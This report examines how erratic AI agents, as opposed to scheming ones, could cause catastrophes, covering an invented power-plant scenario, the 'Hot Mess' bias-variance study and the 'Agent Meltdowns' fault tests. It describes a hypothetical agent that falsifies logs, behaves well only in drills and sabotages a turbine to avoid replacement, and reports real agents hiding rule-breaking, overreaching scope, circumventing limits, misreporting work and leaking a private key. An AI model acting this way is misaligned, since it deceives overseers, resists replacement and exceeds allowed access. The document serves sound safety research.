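# How Capable but Erratic AI Agents Could Cause a Catastrophe Without a Hidden Goal

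## What an erratic agent is, and how it differs from a scheming one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Most writing on how such agents could cause a catastrophe is about agents that secretly pursue a goal of their own. A smaller literature is about capable agents with wide access that could do great harm because their behaviour is inconsistent and self-undermining, not because they are pursuing such a goal.

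Suppose an agent at a gas-fired power plant reads the alarms, keeps the maintenance schedule and adjusts the load on the turbine. One night a cooling pump reports a fault. The agent tries to look up the pump but opens the record of another unit with a nearly identical number, concludes that the alarm is false, and silences it. When the temperature climbs, the agent correctly lowers the load, but forty steps later, having lost track of the reason, it raises the load again. The turbine overheats and fails. If the same night were repeated from the same state, the agent might well phone the duty engineer instead.

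In a contrasting case, the plant, pump and alarm are the same, but the operator plans to replace the agent in the spring, and the agent aims to stay in service, though nobody gave it that aim. A long outage would postpone the replacement. So the agent silences an alarm it has correctly judged to be genuine, records a sensor fault in the log, and keeps the load high until the turbine fails. In drills, where it detects signs of a test, it handles pump faults perfectly. If the same night were run again, the turbine would probably fail again, perhaps in a different way.

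An erratic agent and a scheming one can leave much the same damage and much the same logs, so a single incident may not be enough to tell them apart. Engineers might be able to distinguish them by running the agent repeatedly or by observing what it does when the circumstances change.

The agent that mixed up the pumps is *erratic*, meaning that it is capable, but its harmful actions vary from run to run or undermine its own task, and serve no stable goal. It has to be capable because people wouldn't let a system that usually fails control a turbine. The agent that was trying to stay in service has a *hidden goal*, an aim that an AI system pursues across situations and conceals from the people in charge of it. Its false log entry and its good conduct in drills are *scheming*, which means deliberately deceiving overseers to advance a hidden goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in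 AI models* (2025) compares scheming to a stock trader breaking the law to earn more and hiding it so well that the trader seems honest and unusually skilled to outsiders. *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, starts from a system that is much better than people at steering events and consistently pursues goals incompatible with theirs. An erratic agent could be just as capable, but it would not consistently pursue any such goal.

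*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. If the plant graded its agent on the number of open alarms, an agent that closed alarms without checking the pumps would be reward hacking. An agent that did this every time, and openly, would be neither erratic nor scheming.

### Deception without a hidden goal

An AI system can easily lie without having an agenda, though people tend to treat a lie as proof of one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming anything about what a system experiences. One of its examples is a game-playing AI that explained its failure to answer another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend, a lie that served no obvious long-range aim.

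According to OpenAI, the most common failures in ordinary use are simple deceptions, such as a model claiming to have finished a task when it has not. In an assessment listed on its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, sometimes falsified data, feigned completion, broke rules or denied its earlier actions. Apollo still judged the model likely incapable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. This conclusion is about the model's ability, so it is little evidence of what goal, if any, the model had.

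Even a deliberate cover-up does not necessarily mean that an agent has a hidden goal. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic described rare cases in which earlier versions broke a rule, apparently knew they had, and tried to hide it. One version found the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not look too accurate. Anthropic was fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated goal. Anthropic was interpreting its own model, but it drew on the model's internal activations as well as its words.

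An agent can also have a stable wrong goal without deceiving anyone. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal and pursued it openly.

Counting lies is therefore a poor way to measure scheming. OpenAI's tests use "covert actions", the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task, as a proxy for scheming, so a single muddled cover-up would count. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, comes closer to measuring deception that serves a goal. Scheming rates rose sharply when the researchers gave agents an explicit long-term goal, reaching between 74% and 81% for the four models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. These figures show how readily an agent will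 scheme for a goal it has been given, but they are much weaker evidence about whether agents form such goals unprompted. Some agents did seem able to work out covert strategies from their role and tools alone.

### Misalignment and mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws a related distinction. It divides the risks of severe harm into misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise from interactions among many parties. Misalignment covers harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that causes harm without the system knowing that it would. The paper's example, which is close to the invented one, is an agent running a power grid that is unaware a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out.

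Whether harm counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the system caused it knowingly, and Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly. They call harm misalignment when it has *intrinsic* reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the model or its training. The model need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. *Extrinsic* reasons lie in the surroundings. For example, if a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told the model about the funeral, the harm counts as a mistake.

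On this definition, the confused plant agent's accident may count as misalignment even though the agent had no hidden goal. If the maintenance record had been wrong, the cause would have been outside the model, and the accident would count as a mistake. But the right record existed, and the agent opened another one. A tendency to confuse similar unit numbers is a property of the model, and a probe might find it. Shah and colleagues accept that misalignment can occur without a hidden goal. Their examples include loan-scoring systems biased against minority groups and assistants that echo the user's opinion, neither of which has a long-range aim.

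Variation from run to run makes the test even harder to apply. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. The model sets the probability of a bad choice, but the random draw happens outside it. If one run in fifty ends in a wrecked turbine, whether that run had an intrinsic reason depends on whether we look at the probability or the draw. Erratic behaviour can therefore fall under more than one of DeepMind's categories, because "erratic" describes a pattern over many runs, while the categories describe the reason for a given output.

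In their framework, the closest thing to a hidden goal is "deceptive alignment", in which a system pursues a long-horizon goal that it knows its developers do not share, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. This is the risk that concerns them most, but they acknowledge a weak step in the argument. They rate the chance that training produces undesirable long-horizon goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and as of April 2025 they had not observed it.

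Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside. They argue that defences built to stop an adversary should also stop an accident, and that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They allow two main exceptions: an agent doing novel research that develops a harmful technology without recognising the danger, and military uses, where competition pushes people to deploy systems despite the risk. The argument is good, but as they acknowledge, it depends on people continuing to apply those precautions to AI systems. An agent that holds an operator's credentials is already inside many of the defences that keep attackers out.

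Recent models have made the categories harder to separate. Anthropic calls a model's behavior "reckless" when the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicit safety constraints, and does not mean the word to imply anything about the model's reasoning. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. By DeepMind's test, this is misalignment because the model knowingly caused harm, even though it was serving the user. If such actions also follow no steady pattern, the agent is erratic as well.

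Other cases are more clearly mistakes, at least in part. In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the open internet. The incorrect instructions mattered because an action that would be harmless in a simulation can do damage on a live network.

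### From an error to a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe means mass casualties, or the lasting loss of an essential service or of financial order. A region without electricity for weeks would be a catastrophe. The wrecked turbine, a deleted company database, and a trading loss that ruins a single firm are costly incidents. Shah and colleagues set a higher threshold, harm that is significant for humanity, so their low estimate for mistakes does not directly apply to events between the two thresholds.

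None of this requires an AI system to take power. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which people can lose through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. The paper adds that control exists at several levels. The plant's owner may lose control of a turbine while the region keeps its power supply. Roughly speaking, that is an incident, and it would become a catastrophe if the region lost its supply too.

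Getting across that gap takes a *pathway*, a chain with four links.

The *first error* is a wrong record, a misread instruction or a forgotten reason, and such errors will happen. In a later system card, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all in pursuit of the user's task rather than an independent goal. At 0.01%, ten million completions would contain a thousand such actions. Nearly all of them would presumably cause no harm, and whether one does depends on the rest of the chain.

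*Access* is what the agent can reach and what it has authority to do there. Bengio and colleagues, writing about loss of control, ask how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has into them, and what it is permitted to do. The same questions apply to an agent with no goal of its own. If a confused agent can change a turbine setting itself, rather than only recommend a change, its mistake can take effect without an engineer reviewing it first.

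An *amplifier* turns a local fault into a widespread one. It may be physical, as when the loss of one plant overloads its neighbours. It may also come from the agents themselves, because errors can pass from one to another and agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. If forty plants ran the invented agent and numbered their pumps the same way, the mix-up could happen at all of them. Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence of such correlated failures in deployed systems is still limited.

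*Failed recovery* means nobody stops the harm or repairs it in time. Agents make this more likely because they act directly, which leaves people fewer chances to step in. An erratic agent may also keep issuing commands while staff try to undo the earlier ones. A spare turbine or an operator who can run the plant by hand can still prevent a catastrophe after everything else has gone wrong.

A schemer would look for the gaps in all four places, while an erratic agent would hit them only by accident. Accident theory, the study of how ordinary faults combine in complex systems, is largely about how often that happens.

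### The 2023 essay

The idea that advanced AI might be dangerous because it is erratic owes much to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a March 2023 essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He argued that the familiar story of a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal rests on an unstated assumption that machines become more coherent as they become more intelligent, so that a single fixed aim explains what they do. He observed that people are intelligent, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He hypothesized instead that greater intelligence tends to bring less coherence. He thought the resulting failures would pose risks more like industrial accidents than like a takeover.

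He then tried to test this hypothesis by surveying 14 acquaintances who had research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning, without telling them what it was. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, including AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked the whole set by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, following instructions to judge how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed set of goals. Nobody ranked both. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence.

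The main weakness of the survey is its coherence rankings. Participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein wrote that this should raise suspicion about what the question had measured. One explanation he offered is that a clever creature's plans are harder to follow, so an observer may mistake them for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and just harder to read. He called the survey a pilot, and its results are only preliminary evidence. A footnote proved more useful because it restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, the repeatable and changeable parts of a model's error, which later researchers could measure directly in AI models.

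A less coherent agent is not necessarily less dangerous. Humans run the planet, even though Sohl-Dickstein uses them as an example of a "hot mess", his term for an incoherent agent. He suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability triples while that fraction halves, effective capability still rises by half.

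He thought incoherence, unlike a concealed goal, would be obvious at every stage of development, and he found this reassuring. That now looks doubtful for agents that fail rarely. When Anthropic first used early versions of Mythos Preview internally, it did not know how much risk their reckless actions posed, because it had difficulty reproducing in automated tests the long sessions on networked computers in which those actions occurred.

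## Measuring whether AI failures are consistent or random

In the summer of 2025, Sohl-Dickstein and four other researchers began an experiment based on his footnote about bias and variance. Their paper, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), measures how much of a model's error is bias and how much is variance. They did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic and presented it in April 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The study is probably the most direct attempt so far to find out whether capable models fail more like the confused plant agent or more like the one whose goal was to stay in service, though it measures something narrower.

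### How error-incoherence works

A single wrong answer looks the same whether the model would always give it or happened to give it once. So the researchers put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy has bias, and a scale that gives a different reading each time for the same object has variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. To score a whole test, the researchers summed the variance and the error over all the questions, then divided the first sum by the second.

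Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times and comparing the copies. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and varied only the random draws and, on some tests, the sample questions in the prompt. The variance they measured is therefore close to what an operator would see when running one agent repeatedly.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer is represented by a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). Statisticians call this "one-hot" coding. The error of one attempt is the squared distance between its list and the correct list. This is 0 for a right answer and 2 for any wrong one, because two numbers are off by 1.

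If a model picks B every time, its average answer is B. No attempt differs from the average, so the variance and the error-incoherence are both 0.

Now take a model that errs with probability p and spreads its wrong answers evenly over B, C and D. Its expected error is 2p. Its average answer is (1 − p, p/3, p/3, p/3), and the squared distance from there to the correct list is p² + 3 × (p/3)², or 4p²/3. That is the bias² term. The variance is whatever remains, 2p − 4p²/3, and dividing it by 2p gives

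error-incoherence = 1 − 2p/3

A model that is wrong half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.67, while one that is wrong a tenth of the time scores 0.93. The score rises as unsystematic errors become rarer because bias² shrinks with the square of the error rate p, while total error shrinks only in proportion to p. A more incoherent model can therefore be one that fails less often.

| How the model answers one question | Attempts that are wrong | Error-incoherence |
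|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 100% | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among all four options | 75% | 0.50 |
| Errs half the time, over all the wrong options | 50% | 0.67 |
| Errs a tenth of the time, always with the same wrong option | 10% | 0.90 |
| Errs a tenth of the time, over all the wrong options | 10% | 0.93 |

The last two rows of the table show a problem with trying to detect hidden goals this way. When errors are rare, a model that always errs in the same direction scores almost as high as one that errs in every direction. An agent that sabotaged its turbine in exactly the same way in one run out of fifty would score 0.98. The score would fall to 0 only if the engineers worked out what distinguished those runs, such as a message about the agent's replacement, and tested that situation separately.

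For most of their multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on cross-entropy, which measures error in probabilities. In this version, the average answer is a geometric mean. They also ran the squared-error version and found the same overall patterns.

### The tasks and the models

The researchers chose tasks with a definite right answer because they needed a target to measure bias against. Two were multiple-choice tests, GPQA (very hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). The models attempted each question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of sample questions. The researchers also asked the leading models to give a probability for every option instead of a single choice, so that their answers could show uncertainty.

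SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs reported faults in real software, is closer to the plant agent's job. The researchers ran each model 30 times on each of 500 faults, with at most an hour and 250 messages per run. They scored each run by the unit tests (small automatic checks) that the repaired program passed.

Other questions concerned safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. In the multiple-choice form, the target was the option the test's designers had labelled safe. The researchers then let the models answer freely, without options. With no target, they could not calculate bias, so they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured only how widely the answers spread.

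For the last task, which was artificial, the researchers trained small neural networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The network proposed a step, moved, and proposed the next step from its new position. This is a toy version of an agent pursuing a goal, with the advantage that the goal is known.

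The leading models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of size, the researchers used Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All the models date from summer 2025 or earlier, so they are now well behind the frontier.

Thirty attempts gave stable averages for a whole test, but not necessarily for any one question. An error that a model makes once in a thousand attempts has about a 3% chance of appearing in 30. Such rare errors may matter most for an agent in a power plant.

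### Longer runs

The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups, and found higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead, o4-mini's error-incoherence started high and rose slowly, while o3-mini's started lowest and rose fastest. Free-form answers to the safety questions also generally varied more as the reasoning got longer. In one of the most variable cases, a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every attempt.

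Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain any link between reasoning length and error-incoherence. To control for this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The way the metric is calculated does not easily explain this result. Scattered errors score higher when they are rarer, but the models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, which by itself should have lowered the score.

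Long reasoning may not cause the scatter. A question may have one wrong option that a short argument can reach and three that need a long one, in which case long attempts would scatter more whichever model was answering. Or the cause may run the other way, if wavering between two options makes a model take longer to finish. Deliberately lengthening the reasoning can test this, and the results are mixed. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that allows more reasoning before an answer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget may give a model more room to backtrack and correct itself. But they also cite work by Ghosal and others, who extended models' reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" and found that the outputs became more variable.

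A long run is a warning sign, but shortening the run might not help. An operator could still treat an agent as less predictable than normal when it has taken far more steps than usual to handle a routine alarm.

### Larger models

Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the researchers call that trend noisy. Results for the Gemma3 and Llama3 families were broadly similar, except that Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

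Arithmetic may partly explain this. As scattered errors become rarer, bias² falls faster than variance even if the kind of error stays the same, and that alone could raise variance's share of the error on hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors may sometimes be mistakes in the answer key, which the researchers assumed had none. If the key is wrong on a few questions, a perfect model will appear to make the same mistake on them every time, and those questions will increasingly dominate the score as models improve.

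In the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as networks got larger, so they learned where the bottom of the bowl was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues regard this as a small-scale test of whether a model acquires the right goal before it becomes good at pursuing goals. The result is suggestive, but this is a different kind of variance. The researchers always took the network's most probable output, so the spread comes from different starting points, and a repeat from the same start would follow the same path.

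A 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the smallest networks had high bias because they could not follow the path and stalled, which is different from aiming at the wrong place. If bias can come from inability, a fall in bias as networks grow is weak evidence that they are learning better goals.

### Averaging several attempts

If a model's errors are random, averaging its answers should cancel them out. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging E attempts divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. In the worked example, averaging eight attempts would lower error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.20 for the model that is wrong half the time.

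Hägele and colleagues point out that repetition is usually impractical for agents, because they can't undo an action and try again. If an agent lets a turbine overheat, for example, it can't reverse the damage. But an operator could still use repetition before an action, for example by asking for eight separate diagnoses of the pump and silencing the alarm only if they agree. This would catch a slip that happens one night in fifty, but not a mix-up that the agent makes every time. Consulting a different company's model might not catch the mix-up either, since research that Hägele and colleagues cite found that larger models tend to share errors even across developers.

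### Why errors might scatter

Hägele and colleagues did not test any mechanism, but they offer two reasons to expect inconsistent failures. The first is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning it moves from one state to the next, and such systems do not generally head for a fixed target. Developers have to train a model to do so. They add that systems that optimise a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would almost never be one.

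The measure-zero argument is weak evidence about real models. The LessWrong post quotes a reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models produce it. Developers train systems to complete long tasks rather than picking them at random. The argument therefore supports only a more modest claim, that consistent pursuit of a goal takes work to instil, as every other useful property does. It doesn't show whether this takes more work than instilling the right goal.

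The other, more practical reason is that small deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions are hard to undo. Both were true of the plant agent's actions that night.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because a correct answer on GPQA is what the examiner wants. But they worry that where the objective is badly specified, the second part would come to dominate as models improve, because better training reduces the other errors but not this one. A plant agent graded on its number of open alarms, for example, would become more reliable at closing alarms, whether or not the faults behind them were fixed. The researchers therefore conclude that research on reward hacking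 has become relatively more important.

### From test errors to industrial accidents

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

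The experiments support only some of the steps needed to get from a multiple-choice test to that reactor. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can't be used to predict how many accidents to expect. A model's score could rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while its error rate fell a hundredfold, and the plant would be far safer. The tests also ignore severity. A failed unit test counts the same whether the program draws a chart or controls a valve, so a model's worst errors could be consistent even if most of its errors are not.

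The forecast also leaves out that scattered errors are unlikely to hit many copies of an agent at once. Suppose a heatwave sets off pump alarms on the same night at all forty plants that run the same agent. If each copy has an independent one-in-fifty chance of wrecking its turbine, the region should expect to lose about one turbine, and the chance of losing ten or more is around one in 200 million. But if the heatwave triggers an error that the model makes every time, all forty turbines fail together. Without an amplifier, random errors tend to remain incidents. In this respect, high error-incoherence is partly good news, and consistent errors deserve more attention even when no hidden goal causes them.

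The length result does support a claim about testing. If errors on long tasks vary from run to run, one clean trial is poor evidence that the next will be clean, and an investigator who replays an accident may not be able to reproduce the failure.

### Objections, replies and revisions

Most of the criticism has been about the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. In the paper's original wording, "incoherence" meant only the share of error that comes from variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper switches from this technical sense to the everyday one when it draws conclusions about alignment. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Such a model is almost perfectly "incoherent" but almost never wrong, so its incoherence score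 is no reason to think it could not pursue a goal.

The objection is right about the word, as the worked example also shows. One of the researchers accepted it in a comment under the post and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher distinguished this from two other properties that people call coherence, which are making few errors and making similar errors within a single run. The study measured neither, though the second would have been especially useful here because an agent that undermines its own task does so within a run.

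A better defence of the underlying idea is that a capable system with the wrong goal would have little reason to act at random, since it could usually tell which action served the goal best. Its failures should then resemble one another, as they did for the agent that kept returning to the coin's old position. On this view, scattered failures in a strong model are evidence against a steady wrong goal, but the evidence is weak. Acting partly at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in poker. Also, a schemer that behaves well whenever it detects a test would add no consistent errors to the data, so the metric would measure only its unintentional mistakes.

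The researchers revised both the paper and the blog post. According to quotations in the LessWrong post, the blog post originally described the results as "evidence" about future failures. It now describes them as "a piece of evidence" and refers almost throughout to the incoherence of *errors*. The researchers also removed a heading about the findings shifting alignment priorities, and replaced a paragraph on the dangers of unpredictability with one on the limits of the method. The paper's abstract still includes the statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". This is true, but the critic reasonably calls it selective, because in many comparisons greater size made no difference or made errors more consistent.

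In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) argues that the method measures how a model's outputs cluster around the answers to a test, and cannot detect a model that stays consistent while slowly losing touch with reality. She calls this "epistemic drift" and warns regulators against building policy on a measure that misses it. She is right about fixed targets, because a test with last year's answers will not reveal that the facts have changed. With up-to-date answers, however, steady drift would show up as growing bias, so the problem is outdated answers more than the formula. Kinne offers no measurements of drift in language models, and she founded a company with a method for detecting it. She also reads Hägele and colleagues as advising organisations to prevent accidents *rather than* constrain misaligned goals, but they recommend preventing accidents "rather than solely" defending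 against coherent malicious behaviour.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post from March 2026, makes the more constructive criticism that scatter can have quite different causes. An agent may read something important early on and lose track of it thousands of words later, as the plant agent did when it forgot why it had lowered the load. It may never look for a fact that was one query away. Or it may have every relevant fact in view and still choose badly because its training left it with the wrong priorities. The post proposes two tests to distinguish these causes. If repeating the forgotten information just before the decision fixes the behaviour, the agent had lost track of it. If explicitly offering the agent a chance to ask for more information fixes the behaviour, the agent had failed to look. The post attributes any failure that neither change fixes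 to the agent's values. It predicts that lost information accounts for most of the scatter in long runs, but it reports no results. The experiment looks inexpensive to run, and engineers could learn from it what to repair, which they cannot learn from error-incoherence.

The broadest objection accepts all of the study's findings but denies that they are reassuring. If a system is good enough at achieving outcomes, people in its way are in danger however messy it is. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* imagines a young civilisation of orcas, which would be much safer living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even though the worm may be more coherent than the humans. Other commenters add that AI companies are working hard to make agents that can follow a plan over long periods, and that customers will not pay for agents that can't.

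The commercial argument is strong, but it concerns the number of errors. Developers train models to fail less often. They don't usually select for whether the remaining failures are consistent, so demand for reliable agents doesn't tell us whether those failures will be consistent or random. The orca objection is a good reply to anyone who finds messiness comforting, but it doesn't weaken the case for accidents. A model's messiness may also change. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commentary on the 2023 essay, observes that language models can take on more goal-directed characters when a prompt calls for them.

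### Newer models

The models in the Hot Mess study are no longer current, but newer models still make inconsistent errors. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers scored models both on single attempts and on whether they were right every time, across repeated attempts and across the whole family.

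The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistency, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. All five also scored 100% on a looser measure, which gives credit for a family if a model succeeds within four tries, so their failures were mostly lapses on tasks they could do. Across all 18 models, the gap between the looser and stricter measures ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

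This broadly fits the Hot Mess picture, but the two studies measure different things. If a model always miscounted the mugs in one photograph and never in the other three, it would fail the family, and Kelly and colleagues would record an inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues would score the same mistake as pure bias, with an error-incoherence of 0. The exam also overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, because its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

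Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did on text and symbols. This is a concern for anyone who plans to have an agent read gauges through a camera. Every question in the exam is a single exchange without tools, because Kelly and colleagues wanted the results to reflect the model and not the software around it. The exam therefore cannot show whether errors in the models of late 2026 still become less consistent as a run gets longer.

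## Tests of agents with no attacker: harmless errors and long runs

Agents that use tools have to deal with problems that don't arise in a single exam question, such as a missing web page, a service that refuses further requests or a late delivery. Researchers have tested how agents react to such problems and how long they can keep doing a simple job before they go wrong. In most of these tests, nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

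### Harmless faults

In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University gave agents easy tasks and then introduced a harmless fault. They coined the term *accidental meltdown* for unsafe behaviour by an agent in response to such a fault, with no attacker present. Despite the name, many of the agents kept working quite skilfully, but on things nobody had asked them to do.

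Each agent ran in a container, a self-contained computing environment, and the researchers' software sat between the agent and its files and network connection. When the agent requested a certain web page, this software could return a 404 error, which means the page doesn't exist, or a 429 error, which means the server has had too many requests. Other runs had a missing file, a locked file, or a script that needed software the computer didn't have. The agent could still reach the rest of the internet, so it could look elsewhere for whatever was missing.

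The researchers used four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results: OpenAI's Codex, Claw Code, HAL Generalist Agent and Magentic-One. They tested six OpenAI models (GPT-4o to GPT-5.4), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. Not every model ran in every harness, and GPT-5 accounted for nearly half of the runs with faults.

To build a list of unsafe behaviours, the researchers had a model search the GPT-5 logs for risky actions, then reviewed and sorted the candidates themselves. They settled on 13 behaviours in five groups:

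- *Scope overreach*: searching the computer or the web far beyond the task, reading unrelated local files, or passing on personal details scraped from websites
- *Misleading reporting*: making false or unsupported claims about what the agent did or found
- *Unauthorised outreach*: contacting third parties, or preparing to
- *Boundary subversion*: getting round a website's limits, seeking administrator rights, changing file permissions, switching off connection security, or telling the user to weaken a protection
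- *Unauthorised access and disclosure*: trying to open protected files, or revealing private content

A model then labelled every run and rated each behaviour's severity as low, medium or high. Of the 1,920 runs with a fault, 1,244 (65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. A pilot with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness gave almost the same rate, 53 of 80 runs (66%).

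| Fault | Runs | Runs with a medium or severe meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Web server refuses further requests (429) | 180 | 92% |
| File requires administrator rights | 180 | 89% |
| Local file is missing | 180 | 81% |
| Agent lacks permission to read a file | 180 | 80% |
| Web page is missing (404) | 840 | 70% |
| Web page arrives without some of the requested details | 180 | 14% |
| Script needs software that is missing | 180 | 11% |

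The wording of the tasks may explain the low figure for missing software. In those tasks the user asked whether a script had run, so an agent could answer by reporting that it hadn't. When a file or page was missing, reporting the failure left the user without what they wanted, and the agents usually looked for another way to get it.

In 406 successful runs without a fault, the same labelling procedure found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with faults. The difference is strong evidence that the faults triggered the behaviour, although the comparison leaves out fault-free runs that failed.

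The labels seem fairly reliable. Human experts checked 260 behaviours and agreed with the model's label in 96.5% of cases and with its severity rating in 89.2%. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed 150 of the runs with meltdowns and agreed in 82% of cases that one had occurred. Even if the remaining 18% were all false alarms, and the same proportion held throughout the study, the overall meltdown rate would still be about 53%.

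More importantly, the 65% includes many actions rated "medium" that would do little or no damage. Under the rating guide, repeatedly retrying a server after a refusal can count as circumventing access controls, which is never rated low. Giving the user the exact command that would loosen a file's permissions can also be rated medium. Many system administrators would call this troubleshooting. In the administrator-rights task, the user had asked for a value in the file, and the computer let the agent use those rights without a password, so it is debatable whether using them went against the user's wishes.

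Other cases are hard to defend. After one agent failed to open a protected file, it searched the computer's logs, found that it had administrator rights, and printed all the system's environment settings. These contained the value it was looking for, but also the researchers' private key for their OpenAI account.

In a trial run during the set-up of the study, an agent running GPT-5.2 tried to open a text file on a researcher's website and got a 404 error. It wrote a program to guess other addresses on the site, searched the web until a search engine temporarily blocked it, found the researcher's GitHub account, and read every text file there. One file was a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on creating a bioweapon. The agent had only been looking for a data file, but these questions triggered a safeguard meant for dangerous users. OpenAI flagged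 and blocked the account the agent was using and alerted the billing contact. The incident then escalated to the university's administration and campus security.

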